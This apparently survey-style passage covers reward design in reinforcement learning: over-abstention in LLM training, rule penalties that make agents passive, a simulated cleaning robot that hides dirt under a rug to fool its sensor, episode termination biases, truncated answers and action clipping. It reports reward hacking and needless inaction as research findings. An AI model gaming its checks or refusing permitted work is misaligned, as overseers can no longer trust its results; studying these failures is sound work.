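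A model can learn to abstain too often even when errors carry no penalty. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a model on answerable and unanswerable questions. Wrong answers scored 0, and "I don't know" earned a reward only if the question was unanswerable. The model still replied "I don't know" to 36.2 per cent of the answerable test questions, compared with 18.8 per cent before training. Subtracting 1 point for needless abstention reduced that share to 20.4 per cent and raised accuracy on answerable questions from 46.1 to 57.2 per cent. However, the model also refused fewer of the unanswerable questions, 68.1 per cent instead of 82.4 per cent. The penalty requires training data labelled to show which questions have answers.

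### Penalties on single actions

An agent that works by running commands or making phone calls can avoid most penalties by doing neither. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) looked for a way to make such agents follow rules without becoming passive. Li works for Pine AI, which sells an assistant for phone calls and customer service, and Shi is at the University of Washington. They directed the project by voice while a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper.

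In Li and Shi's method, a fixed program checks every action against a list of rules. For example, if an agent overwrites a file it has not read, training subtracts a penalty from the score of that action alone, which makes the action less likely in that situation. An action that meets an outstanding requirement, such as reading the file first, receives a credit. The agent also receives a reward for completing the task, which is normalised separately from the rule-based scores before the two are added, so that neither dominates. Li and Shi also supply a few scripted demonstrations of compliant behaviour, and phase out the rule-based scores once the agent follows the rules.

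In simulated system administration and customer service, agents trained only on success completed their tasks but broke rules in nearly every episode. With the full method, success stayed high and almost every episode was free of violations. The number of runs is unclear because the title of the results figure gives three and its caption gives five.

Li and Shi also used TerminalBench, a benchmark in which an agent carries out tasks by typing commands into a real computer system. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model five times with each reward.

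| Average over five runs | With penalty | Success reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 0.66 | 3.71 |
| Success rate | 0.097 | 0.122 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |

Violations fell by more than four fifths, and the agent was more active than before, so it was not avoiding the penalty by doing nothing. The difference in success is well within the variation between runs. But as Li and Shi acknowledge, both agents failed about nine times in ten, so the experiment cannot show what the penalty would do to a capable agent, which has more success to lose. Greater activity also does not necessarily mean progress. In a software-repair experiment, rule-based scores raised productive actions from 1.5 per episode to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another, but the agent still repaired nothing. Part of that increase occurred because the scores rewarded such actions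 directly.

The paper's appendix reports three runs that trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems using only penalties. The model lost points for every step that a proof checker rejected and got no reward for finished proofs or credit for progress. Success fell to essentially zero in all three runs. Li and Shi call this an inaction trap, but inaction was the best policy under this objective. The equivalent change in the attempt-or-nothing example is to replace the reward of 10 with 0. An attempt then has a value of −qL, which is negative at every level of skill.

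The runs with a penalty and a credit for progress are closer to the novice's problem. Two of the three collapsed, and the third reached full success. Training could therefore produce an active policy, and chance variation between runs seems to have determined whether it did.

### Four design rules and their evidence

One of the four rules Li and Shi draw from this work is to penalise specific actions that a program can check, and never a lack of progress. They argue that if every unproductive step is penalised, the policy does best by taking no steps. None of their experiments compares the two kinds of penalty. The theorem-proving penalty already targeted a checkable action and still produced inaction, so the rule is not sufficient. *Abstain-R1* penalises a failure to act, needless abstention, and this made the model answer more. A better test of a penalty may be whether the policy can avoid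 it by doing nothing.

The next rule is to keep the reward for success as the main reason to act. The example supports this, since only a reward for success can make attempts worthwhile. The penalty-only runs support it less than they seem to, because they lacked both that reward and the credit, so we can't tell which omission mattered.

Li and Shi also advise pairing every penalty with a credit for the compliant alternative. In theorem proving, adding a credit raised the number of successful runs from none to one in three, so it helped but was not reliable. In a customer-service task, a penalty without a credit gave an average success rate of 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.47 over three runs. One perfect run and two complete failures would produce these figures. Li and Shi describe the penalty as decisive in every run, which may be true of violations but cannot be true of success, because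 success varied so much between runs.

The last rule is that the agent must sometimes try the compliant action, and the check must be hard to fool. The evidence for the first requirement is strong. In one task, the agent had to read an access file and request permission before changing a protected document. If it skipped either step, the computer reported success but changed nothing. The agent never read the access file unprompted, so it never received the reward for doing so, and every method based on reward alone failed completely. With a single demonstration, the agent succeeded every time on new versions of the task.

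The evidence on fooling the check is less direct. Li and Shi replaced the rule-checking program with the model's own judgement of its actions. The model caught every violation, but about 6 per cent of its objections were mistaken. The success rate was zero, and violations were more than twice as frequent as with the program. This suggests that even a fairly accurate judge can be too unreliable to train on, although the comparison covers only three runs.

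In another experiment, on simulated airline customer service, the agent became inactive within a few rounds of training under general rules such as confirming before acting. Rules based on the airline's own procedures avoided this because following them helped to complete the task, but they did no better on average than the success reward alone. Li and Shi designed their method for constraints that have no bearing on success, such as calling only during business hours. The airline result suggests that these are also the riskiest constraints to enforce with a penalty, since the agent gains nothing else by complying, and the four rules do not settle this problem. On TerminalBench, however, the penalty on destructive commands did not make the agent passive.

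### Looking finished

Besides doing nothing, a policy can respond to penalties by falling back on other easy behaviour, such as repeating familiar text. *RLNVR* (Krishnan and Evans, 2025) describes a small language model that learned to write social media posts. Good posts received rewards between 0.1 and 0.8, and the programmers added separate penalties for copying the prompt, repetition and several other faults, more than one of which could apply to a single post. The model fell back on echoing familiar text, including its own instructions, and Krishnan and Evans responded by cutting the penalties by 60 to 75 per cent. They ran no controlled comparison, so this evidence is anecdotal. They also give −0.85 as both the total penalty that caused the problem and the reduced total that fixed it.

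*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) simulates a cleaning robot that can earn its reward without cleaning. The robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of which contain dirt. It can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to a bin, or it can cover the dirt with a rug. A sensor counts the cells that look clean, and the robot's reward is based on this count. The real aim is to get dirt into the bin, but the robot receives no reward for that.

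After 500 training episodes, the robot covered dirt in two cells and delivered no dirt. Its sensor score was 23 out of a possible 24. A penalty that depends on a detector can reward a policy for hiding violations as well as for avoiding them.

Osei then subtracted 2 points whenever the robot covered dirt, and another 2 if it was still carrying dirt at the end of an episode. Each cell that newly looks clean adds 1 point to the sensor score, and its dirt is in the bin, under a rug or still in the robot. The total gain therefore equals deliveries plus penalised events, and subtracting 2 for each penalised event leaves deliveries minus penalised events. So apart from discounting and some small rewards for moving in the right direction, the robot had the right objective, even though it never observed a delivery as such.

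The penalty still did not help the robot discover deliveries. Covering dirt takes one action, but a delivery requires the robot to reach the dirt, pick it up, find the bin and empty itself there. Random exploration rarely produces that sequence, so Osei recorded 20 episodes of correct cleaning and mixed them into training. In an early version, these demonstrations shared a store that held 10,000 steps with the robot's own experience. As the store filled, new experience overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's performance fell back towards its earlier level. Osei then kept the demonstrations in a separate store and drew half of every training batch from it.

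The final robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four units. Osei says it abandoned no dirt either, but the reported totals include one penalised event. Since the robot covered nothing, it must have finished the episode still carrying a unit. The experiment used a single fixed layout, and the penalised robot had demonstrations and 300 extra training episodes that the original robot did not. A run with demonstrations but no penalty would show how much of the improvement came from the penalty.

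## Ending the episode when a limit is broken

Many simulators end an episode as soon as the robot hits something or falls over. The rule is simple to program and sets all later reward to zero. This penalizes the robot without a penalty weight, but only if the remaining rewards would have added up to more than zero. If they would have added up to less, ending the episode raises the robot's total reward.

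Suppose the programmer deducts 1 point per step to make a robot hurry, and the robot is still 50 steps from its destination. Without discounting, continuing earns −50. If a crash ends the episode with a penalty of 20, crashing earns −20, and it remains the better choice as long as the penalty is below 50. Longer training does not help, because the objective itself has changed.

If the robot instead earns 1 point per step, the same crash loses it 70 points, which is the penalty plus the 50 points it would have collected. But a delivery also ends the episode. At a discount factor of 0.99, earning 1 point per step forever is worth 100 points, so if a delivery earns less than 100, the robot does best by waiting outside the door indefinitely.

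In a task that never ends, adding the same constant c to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Such a constant is a shaping reward of the kind Ng and colleagues described, with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state. Their guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy requires a potential of zero wherever an episode can end, so the programmer would have to add an extra cγ/(1 − γ) to the last reward. For c = 1 and γ = 0.99, that is 99 points. A simulator that simply stops omits this extra reward, so the choice of which reward counts as zero affects whether the robot seeks the end or avoids it.

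### Rewards with a fixed sign

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found both effects in adversarial imitation learning. In these methods, a network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that an action came from an expert rather than the learner, and the learner's reward rises with D. One common reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, and another, log D, is never positive. Since the learner receives zero reward after an episode ends, the first formula favours long episodes and the second favours short ones, even before the discriminator has learned anything.

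In their smallest example, the expert goes straight from a start state through a middle state to a goal. A learner that steps back from the middle to the start once gets no reward for that step but collects the reward for the first step twice. With the positive formula and an ideal discriminator, the reward is about 0.30 for the first step and about 0.48 for the last. At a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 0.77 and the detour has a return of 1.06.

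To test the effect of the reward's sign alone, Kostrikov and colleagues fixed D at 0.5, so that every step earned the same positive reward. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, still reached about a third of the expert's score without any demonstrations. The positive formula failed completely on a task where a robot arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible, even with 600 human demonstrations. A third formula can give positive or negative rewards, but early in training the discriminator easily recognises the learner, so rewards are mostly negative and learners commonly end the episode early to avoid more of them.

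Their remedy is to also learn a reward for the time after the episode ends. The program adds an absorbing state, which the learner enters at the end of the episode and never leaves, and the discriminator scores that state like any other. If its reward is r_a, this adds γr_a/(1 − γ) to the return from the last step, the same expression as for the constant c. The arm then quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations. The remedy turns a finite task into an endless one and needs extra software around the simulator, as *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes.

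*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two effects survival bias and termination bias. It also argues that the remedy does not handle tasks where episodes can end in several ways, only some of which complete the task. This matters for constraints because a delivery and a crash both end the trip. A programmer who writes the rewards by hand can give each ending its own value. To make a crash worse than any way of continuing, the penalty must exceed the largest total discounted loss the robot could still incur. With a loss of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, that total is 100.

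### Constraints as Terminations

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, replaced the all-or-nothing ending with a graded one. Their method, Constraints as Terminations, trained Solo, a four-legged robot with twelve joints. Each limit i has a function c_i that is positive when the robot breaks the limit, such as a joint's torque minus 3 newton metres. After each batch of experience, the program computes a termination probability for every step:

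$$\delta = \max_i \; p_i^{\max}\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\,0,\,1\right), \qquad c_i^+ = \max(0, c_i).$$

The excess c_i⁺ is zero when the robot stays within the limit. The program divides it by c_i^max, a moving average of the largest excess in each batch, and caps the result at 1. It then multiplies by p_i^max, the highest termination probability the programmer allows for that limit. The largest result over all limits becomes δ, so a second violation at the same moment doesn't increase δ if its result is smaller.

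Training multiplies the reward of that step and all later rewards by 1 − δ. The robot therefore maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\left(\prod_{t'=0}^{t}\gamma\,(1-\delta_{t'})\right) r_t\right].$$

If a joint exceeds its torque limit by 0.5 newton metres, c_i^max is 1 and p_i^max is 0.25, then δ is 0.125 and the robot keeps 87.5 per cent of its reward from that step on. Ten such steps in a row, which take a fifth of a second on Solo, reduce that share to 26 per cent. The simulation continues, so the robot can practise recovering from a violation. Because the factor also applies to the current reward, a crash penalty on a step with δ = 1 is multiplied by zero.

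Let G be the return the robot would otherwise get from this step on. A violation reduces it to (1 − δ)G, a loss of δG. Unlike a fixed penalty, this loss grows with G. It is therefore small for a beginner with low returns, which should reduce the risk that the robot learns to do nothing. The loss also depends on c_i^max, which changes during training. When the robot improves and c_i^max falls to 0.5, the same excess of 0.5 newton metres gives a δ of 0.25, twice as much as before.

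Chane-Sane and colleagues set p_i^max to 1 for collisions and foot forces, which they call hard constraints. For all other constraints, they raise it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. Under the formula, however, δ reaches 1 only when the excess is at least c_i^max, so a policy loses only part of its future reward when a foot slightly exceeds its force limit.

In simulation on flat ground, averaged over four runs, the method earned a total reward of 683 and exceeded a torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time. The researchers' own version of a penalty-based method earned 593 and exceeded a limit 8 per cent of the time. Two stricter variants learned nothing. One cancelled all future reward at any violation, and the other set p_i^max to 1 for every limit. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that an untrained robot always breaks some limit and so gets no feedback. If so, the failure of these variants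 doesn't show that their objective was wrong.

With the trained policy, the real robot often stood still when commanded to climb stairs sideways, and it succeeded in 42.5 per cent of attempts. The researchers then trained a version in which failing to follow the commanded speed counted as a violation, so the robot could no longer avoid violations by standing still. Success on the same stairs rose to 85 per cent, but the time spent over a torque limit also rose, from 0.3 to 1.8 per cent.

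### When scaling down is a gain

Breaking the limit subtracts δG from the robot's return, which lowers the return only if G, the sum of the remaining rewards, is positive. If G is +10 and δ is 0.5, the robot is left with +5. If G is −4, it is left with −2, so it gains 2 points by breaking the limit.

Chane-Sane and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative, which they say loses no generality as long as rewards have a lower bound. A programmer can add a constant to make all rewards positive, but this also increases the penalty for violations. At a discount factor of 0.99, one extra point per step raises G by up to 100. A violation with a δ of 0.1 then loses the robot up to 10 more points, so it becomes more cautious.

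Robot programmers often subtract penalties for power use and jerky movement from the reward. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues analyzed how Constraints as Terminations affects these penalties. Their simulated robot walks on four legs under lunar gravity and moves an arm to a target pose. The factor 1 − δ shrinks the power penalty too. Power use rises with torque and joint speed, which have their own limits, so the penalty shrinks when the robot breaks those limits, and at δ = 1 using more power adds no penalty.

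Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues conclude that penalties create an incentive to break limits, which is true when G is negative. But reducing the penalties does not by itself make a violation worthwhile, because the violation also reduces the task reward. If a total of +10 consists of 14 points for the task minus 4 points of penalties, a violation that halves both leaves 7 − 2 = 5, which is 5 points lower.

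Their remedy is to make every reward term non-negative. A bonus proportional to exp(−ψ/μ), where ψ is the robot's power use, replaces the penalty for using power. The bonus is largest when the robot uses no power and shrinks towards zero as ψ rises. The constant μ, which is 450 watts for the legs, sets how quickly it shrinks. Since G can no longer be negative, scaling it down can never increase it. However, the remedy does not restore the incentive to save power during a violation, because the factor 1 − δ also shrinks the bonus.

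Bonuses for economy and smoothness also reward a robot for standing still. On the lunar robot, they are worth at most 1.15 points per second, compared with 5 for holding the target pose, and an episode lasts ten seconds whether or not the arm reaches it. If reaching the target ended the episode, the same bonuses would reward the robot for delaying.

No experiment compares the bonuses with ordinary penalties, so only the algebra supports choosing them. The ablations test the effect of removing constraints instead. Without the soft limits, the robot exceeded its knee-torque limit 13.92 per cent of the time, compared with 0.006 per cent when all limits were active. Even with every limit active, it exceeded its speed limit of 0.25 metres per second 11.58 per cent of the time. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues expected this, because targets could be up to 2.5 metres away, and the robot could cover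 that distance in ten seconds without breaking the limit only by moving at exactly the maximum speed throughout. They describe soft constraints as strong preferences rather than guarantees.

### Time limits

Simulators also end episodes for reasons that have nothing to do with the robot's behaviour. A trip may stop after 200 steps so that the next one can start somewhere else. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the learner must not treat such a stop like a crash. A critic v̂ learns by moving its estimate for a state towards a target y, which usually includes its own estimate for the next state s′. If the task has no real deadline, the correct target is

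$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the environment ended the episode}\\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit.}\end{cases}$$

The common mistake is to use a different target:

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode stopped for any reason}\\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step and could continue forever, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the true value of every state is 100. If the critic can't observe the elapsed time and one step in 200 hits the time limit, the mistaken target averages 1 + 0.99 × (199/200) × v̂, where v̂ is the critic's estimate. The estimate settles at about 67, where it equals this average. With a limit of 50 steps, it settles at about 34. If the robot instead loses 1 point per step, the 200-step limit gives an estimate of −67 when the true value is −100, and running out of time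 looks better than continuing.

The error also depends on the agent's behaviour. Pardo and colleagues give the example of an agent that can stay in its starting state or leave it. If it stays for all T steps, the episode appears to have a 1/T chance of ending there at each step. If it always leaves at once, that chance appears to be zero. The critic therefore undervalues the states where an agent that collects high rewards tends to be when time runs out. This biases the gradient, even though the programmer's objective has not changed.

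With the correct target, a Hopper policy trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also reports significant improvements from this change, especially for Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the time limit more easily.

When the deadline is part of the task, the target at the deadline is just the reward r, but the learner needs to know how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues describe a program that can wait for no reward or jump into a trap, where it earns 1 point immediately and loses 1 point on every later step. The best policy is to jump on the last step, but a program that doesn't know the time left can do no better than never jumping. When the simulated robot Hopper was given the time left, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance. Without that information, and with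 no discounting, it learned in some cases to stay in place and collect its bonus for not falling.

### Truncated answers

Language-model training has a similar cut-off, a maximum number of tokens (words or parts of words) per response. A response stopped there usually lacks a final answer, and programmers often score it as a failure. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, points out that this can penalise sound reasoning merely for its length. The recipe builds on GRPO, which has no critic to estimate what the unfinished response would have been worth.

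*DAPO* offers two alternatives. Overlong filtering leaves truncated responses out of the update. Soft overlong punishment adds a length penalty to the reward, which is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. For a response of |y| tokens the penalty is

$$R_{\text{length}}(y)=\begin{cases}0, & |y|\le L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}\\[2pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}})-|y|}{L_{\text{cache}}}, & L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}<|y|\le L_{\max}\\[4pt] -1, & |y|>L_{\max}.\end{cases}$$

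In the experiments, L_max was 20,480 tokens and L_cache was 4,096, so the penalty began at 16,384 tokens. A right answer of 18,432 tokens earned a reward of 0.5, and a wrong answer of the same length earned −1.5.

On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, filtering raised accuracy from 30 to 36 per cent, an unrelated change raised it to 38, and soft punishment then raised it to 41. Each change was added to the ones before it, so these figures don't show what soft punishment would achieve alone. Some of the difference may also be noise. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 1.2 points for scores on this test when a model attempts each problem 32 times, as in *DAPO*, and that excludes variation between training runs.

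*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* also tested filtering at four length limits while training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. At a limit of about 8,000 tokens, roughly 30 per cent of responses ran over at first, and filtering clearly helped. It helped less at 16,000 and made almost no difference at 24,000. At 32,000, the model trained without filtering did better on all four tests of mathematics and programming, scoring 71.4 per cent on AIME 2024 against 70.2 with filtering. When the researchers let both models write up to 64,000 tokens in the test, the AIME gap halved to 0.6 points. Penalising truncated responses may have taught the model to finish in time, which matters less when the test allows more tokens.

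Filtering can also encourage long responses. Training makes a wrong answer less likely if it finishes in time, but a response that runs over has no effect on the update, so running over is safer than being wrong. *VL Norm* (2025) tested both of *DAPO*'s remedies on an arithmetic game with a 3-billion-parameter model, and neither was effective. Filtering produced the longest responses and soft punishment the shortest. *VL Norm* attributes soft punishment's poor exploration and performance to those short responses. The method that scored best in the comparison was the one *VL Norm* proposes.

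The soft penalty is still in use. In *ReSPO* (2026), it starts at 4,096 tokens and reaches −1 at the response limit. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) extends it to agents with different budgets. A success there earns 1 and a failure 0, so the paper halves the penalty. A success that uses the whole budget then earns 0.5, whereas the full penalty would reduce it to 0, the same as a quick failure.

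## Clipping actions to fixed bounds

A motor accepts commands only within a range, say from −1 for full reverse to 1 for full forward. The policy that drives it is usually a Gaussian. For each state, a network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the program draws a proposed action u from the bell curve they define. A Gaussian can produce any real number, so the program clips u to the range, which turns a proposal of 1.8 into an executed action of 1. Gymnasium, a library of simulated tasks, provides a wrapper that does this. An example in the wrapper's source code clips a proposed action of (5, −2, 0) for Hopper's three motors to (1, −1, 0).

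The factor ∇ log π in the policy-gradient formula is called the action's score. After clipping, a programmer could score either the proposed action or the clipped one. With the Gaussian's formula, only the proposed action gives the right gradient.

### Why the proposed action is the right one

Clipping can be treated as part of the environment's dynamics, which do not depend on the policy's parameters and so add no term to the policy gradient. If a robot's motor commands are clipped at 1, the motor responds to 1.8 exactly as it responds to 1. Multiplying the return from the executed action by the score of the proposed action (the gradient of its log-probability) therefore gives, on average, the gradient of the return that the robot earns with clipping in place.

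Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, proved the same for projection onto more complicated sets of allowed actions. They warn that the score must be computed from the action sampled before projection. Projection moves many sampled actions to the same point on the boundary, which creates spikes of probability that an ordinary density cannot describe.

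Widely used code follows this rule. OpenAI's Baselines library clips actions for the simulator but stores the original ones for training, according to *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022). Stable-Baselines3 also computes the log-probability from the sampled action and passes a separate clipped copy to the environment (*Source code for stable_baselines3.common.on_policy_algorithm*).

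When every proposal beyond a bound has the same consequences as the bound itself, the proposed action and the clipped one have the same value, so using the clipped action in the value function does not bias the gradient. Some papers nevertheless call the gradient biased. *Improving Stochastic Policy Gradients in Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chou, Maturana and Scherer, 2017) states that physical bounds introduce a bias when the policy is Gaussian. *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025), which trains a legged robot to skateboard, attributes the bias to using the clipped action in the value function while the Gaussian puts probability outside the range. The skateboarding paper also objects that proposals far outside the range add large terms to the gradient, but those terms make the estimate noisier without shifting its average.

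### Averaging over the clipped actions

For a proposal u, the score with respect to the mean of a Gaussian is (u − μ)/σ². If the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, about 84 per cent of proposals exceed the upper bound of 1. A proposal of 1.1 has a score of −1.6 and a proposal of 2.5 has a score of +4. Both run the motor at full speed and lead to the same return, so the difference between their scores adds only noise to the gradient estimate.

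Fujita and Maeda (2018), in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, removed this noise by replacing the density beyond each bound with the total probability of being clipped there. If Π(x) is the probability that a proposal falls below x, and the range runs from l to h, the score becomes

$$\bar\psi(u)=\begin{cases}\nabla_\theta \log \Pi(l) & \text{if } u\le l\\ \nabla_\theta \log \pi(u) & \text{if } l<u<h\\ \nabla_\theta \log\big(1-\Pi(h)\big) & \text{if } u\ge h.\end{cases}$$

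In the motor example, every proposal above 1 now has a score of about +0.58. This is the average of the scores it replaces, so the expected gradient stays the same. The old scores varied around that average with a standard deviation of about 1.6, and using a single score removes that variation. If every action had a return of 1 and no baseline were subtracted, the variance of the update would fall from 4 to about 1.9.

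The method requires that rewards and later states depend only on the executed action. If the programmer also penalises the policy for proposing actions far outside the range, Fujita and Maeda use the ordinary score for that immediate reward and the new score for the future return.

They tested the method in 2018 on ten simulated robot tasks with PPO and its predecessor, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), using 50 runs of a million steps for each combination of task and algorithm. The new score improved the average area under the learning curve by enough to meet the paper's significance threshold on seven tasks with PPO and four with TRPO. (The paper's text gives three and seven, which does not match its table.) On Humanoid, a simulated human body, the new score raised the average from 3,107 to 3,650 with ten million steps of PPO. On a related task where the body has to stand up, the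 average fell from about 105,300 to 101,800, a difference just short of the threshold.

In a simpler test, where the policy had to choose a number close to zero, the improvement almost disappeared when each update used 100 actions instead of five. It also shrank when the standard deviation was so small that few proposals fell outside the range. The method is therefore most useful with small batches and frequent clipping, and trying it requires changing only one formula.

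Lower variance does not help much when the true gradient is tiny. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Truncated Gaussian Policy for Debiased Continuous Control*, found that the means of a PPO policy trained on HalfCheetah reached a magnitude of 3 to 5, beyond the bound of 1. At a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, about one proposal in 32,000 falls within the range. If full speed earns 1 point more than anything slower, the gradient with respect to the mean is 0.48 at a mean of 1.5 and 0.0003 at a mean of 3. If a slower speed later becomes better, the gradient has the right sign but is too small to bring the mean back quickly.

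Lee and colleagues call the tendency to pick extreme commands "boundary action bias", which is different from a biased gradient. They describe a loop in which clipping produces many boundary actions, training reinforces them unless they are clearly unsuitable, and the policy's mean moves further out. Lee and colleagues also report that policies trained with Fujita and Maeda's score use boundary actions about as often as those trained with standard PPO. This is unsurprising, since both scores have the same expected gradient.

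### Scoring the executed action by mistake

The gradient becomes biased if the program puts the executed action into the unclipped Gaussian's formula. In the motor example, the program then treats each clipped action as a proposal of 1, which gives (1 − 1.5)/0.25 = −2.

| Average score | Proposed action | Fujita and Maeda's score | Executed action, by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped actions (84%) | +0.58 | +0.58 | −2 |
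| Actions within the range (16%) | −3.05 | −3.05 | −3.05 |
| All actions | 0 | 0 | −2.17 |

A baseline cancels out of the expected update only if the scores average zero. Here they average −2.17, so the update depends on how accurate the baseline is. Suppose full speed earns 1 and anything slower earns 0, so the average return is 0.84. The correct update to the mean is +0.48 with any constant baseline. The mistaken update is −1.68 without a baseline and +0.14 with a perfect one. If the critic's estimate, which serves as the baseline, drops below about 0.78, the mistaken update turns negative and training moves the policy away from the best action. This happens because lowering the mean of an unclipped Gaussian centred on 1.5 makes an action of 1 more likely.

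Neither Baselines nor Stable-Baselines3 contains this mistake. The problem described in the skateboarding paper concerns the value function. The risk is greater when a programmer trains on a robot's logs, because they may contain only the commands that reached the motors.

PPO allows a partial check for this error. It weights each action by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that collected the data. The two policies are identical before the first update, so the ICLR Blog Track article advises checking that every ratio is 1. If the program computed the old probability from a proposal of 1.5 but stored the action as 1, the ratio would be 0.61. But if it used the clipped action both times, the ratio would be 1 and the check would miss the error. Averaging the scores over a large batch catches the error in both cases, because the average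 should be close to zero.

### Distributions that stay within the range

Another remedy is to use a policy that never proposes a forbidden action. Chou and colleagues suggested the Beta distribution, which covers the interval from 0 to 1 and is easy to rescale to the motor's range. The network outputs two shape parameters, α and β, and the density is

$$\pi(x)=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\alpha)\,\Gamma(\beta)}\;x^{\alpha-1}(1-x)^{\beta-1},$$

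where Γ is the gamma function, which here makes the total probability 1. The proposed and executed actions are the same, so there is only one action to score. Chou and colleagues reported faster learning and higher scores than with a Gaussian, using TRPO and another algorithm, ACER. Petrazzini and Antonelo (2021), in *Proximal Policy Optimization with Continuous Bounded Action Space via the Beta Distribution*, extended the comparison to PPO on a simulated lunar lander and a racing car. The Beta policies were more stable and performed better, according to the summary in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026). *SOMA* (2026) uses a Beta policy for a four-legged robot that moves stacks of objects, to avoid the pile-up of probability at the bounds that clipping causes.

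A Beta policy has trouble when the best command is the bound itself. With β at 1, it needs an α of about 36 to pick actions in the top 5 per cent of the range 84 per cent of the time, and it then picks actions in the lower 90 per cent only 2 per cent of the time. The clipped Gaussian in the motor example picks actions in that lower region 8 per cent of the time, even though 84 per cent of its actions are exactly at the bound. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the Beta can cause numerical problems near the boundaries.

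The Beta is also harder to use in soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that improves its policy by differentiating the critic's estimate with respect to the action. With a Gaussian, SAC writes each sample as μ + σε, where ε is random noise, and differentiates with respect to μ and σ. The Beta has no such simple formula, so *Soft Actor-Critic with Beta Policy via Implicit Reparameterization Gradients* (2024) computes the derivatives indirectly.

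Lee and colleagues instead cut off the Gaussian at the bounds and rescale the rest so its total probability is 1. With a mean at the upper bound and a standard deviation of 0.5, this truncated Gaussian puts only about 16 per cent of actions within 0.1 of the bound, whereas clipping would put half of them exactly on it. They found that the policy could then avoid extreme commands too much, so they shrink the standard deviation as the mean approaches a bound. This version generally outperformed the ordinary Gaussian and had the highest normalised score of the methods they compared on standard robot simulations.

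### Squashing with tanh

SAC itself usually draws u from a Gaussian and executes a = tanh(u), a smooth S-shaped function that always lies between −1 and 1. *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) calls this the most common action distribution for continuous control. Near the bounds, tanh squeezes a wide range of u into a narrow range of a, so the density of a needs a correction:

$$\log\pi(a\mid s)=\log\mathcal N(u;\mu,\sigma^2)-\sum_i\log\big(1-\tanh^2 u_i\big).$$

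PPO can leave out the correction when it computes its ratio. For a stored sample u, the correction does not depend on the policy's parameters, so it is the same in both probabilities and cancels. SAC has to include it because its objective contains the log-probability itself.

Squashing weakens the gradient near the bounds because SAC multiplies its gradient by the slope of tanh, which is 1 at u = 0 but only about 0.01 at u = 3. *Beyond Distributions* (2025) found that 46.4 per cent of samples from a trained SAC policy had a slope below 0.05. In those samples, u is beyond about ±2.2 and the action is within 0.03 of a bound. *FastDSAC* (2026), on humanoid robots, gives the vanishing slope as a reason to abandon tanh. It uses a plain Gaussian instead and keeps the mean within fixed limits.

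*A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), which trains an underwater robot, favors tanh because hard clipping sets the gradient to zero beyond the bounds. This is true of methods like SAC that differentiate through the action, where a critic can become flat beyond the bounds, but not of PPO, which uses the probability of the unclipped action and never differentiates the clipping step. The ICLR Blog Track article cites a large 2021 comparison in which tanh did better than clipping, but its own implementation uses clipping in order to match the original results.

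### Bonuses for randomness

Many PPO implementations add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the action distribution is, to keep the policy exploring. They usually compute the entropy of the Gaussian before clipping or squashing, and this entropy depends only on σ. The bonus therefore keeps rewarding a larger σ even when the extra spread only pushes more actions to the bounds. Measuring entropy after squashing can change which policy is best, because the bonus is part of the objective.

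He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, used PPO to train a simulated body with 80 leg muscles to walk. Each muscle accepts a command between 0 and 1. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Policy | Actions within 5% of a bound | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped Gaussian, entropy before clipping | 89% | 12,389 |
| Beta, entropy of the Beta | 15% | 13,698 |
| Tanh, entropy before squashing | 71% | 13,829 |
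| Tanh, no entropy bonus | 30% | 16,011 |
| Tanh, entropy after squashing | 19% | 15,539 |

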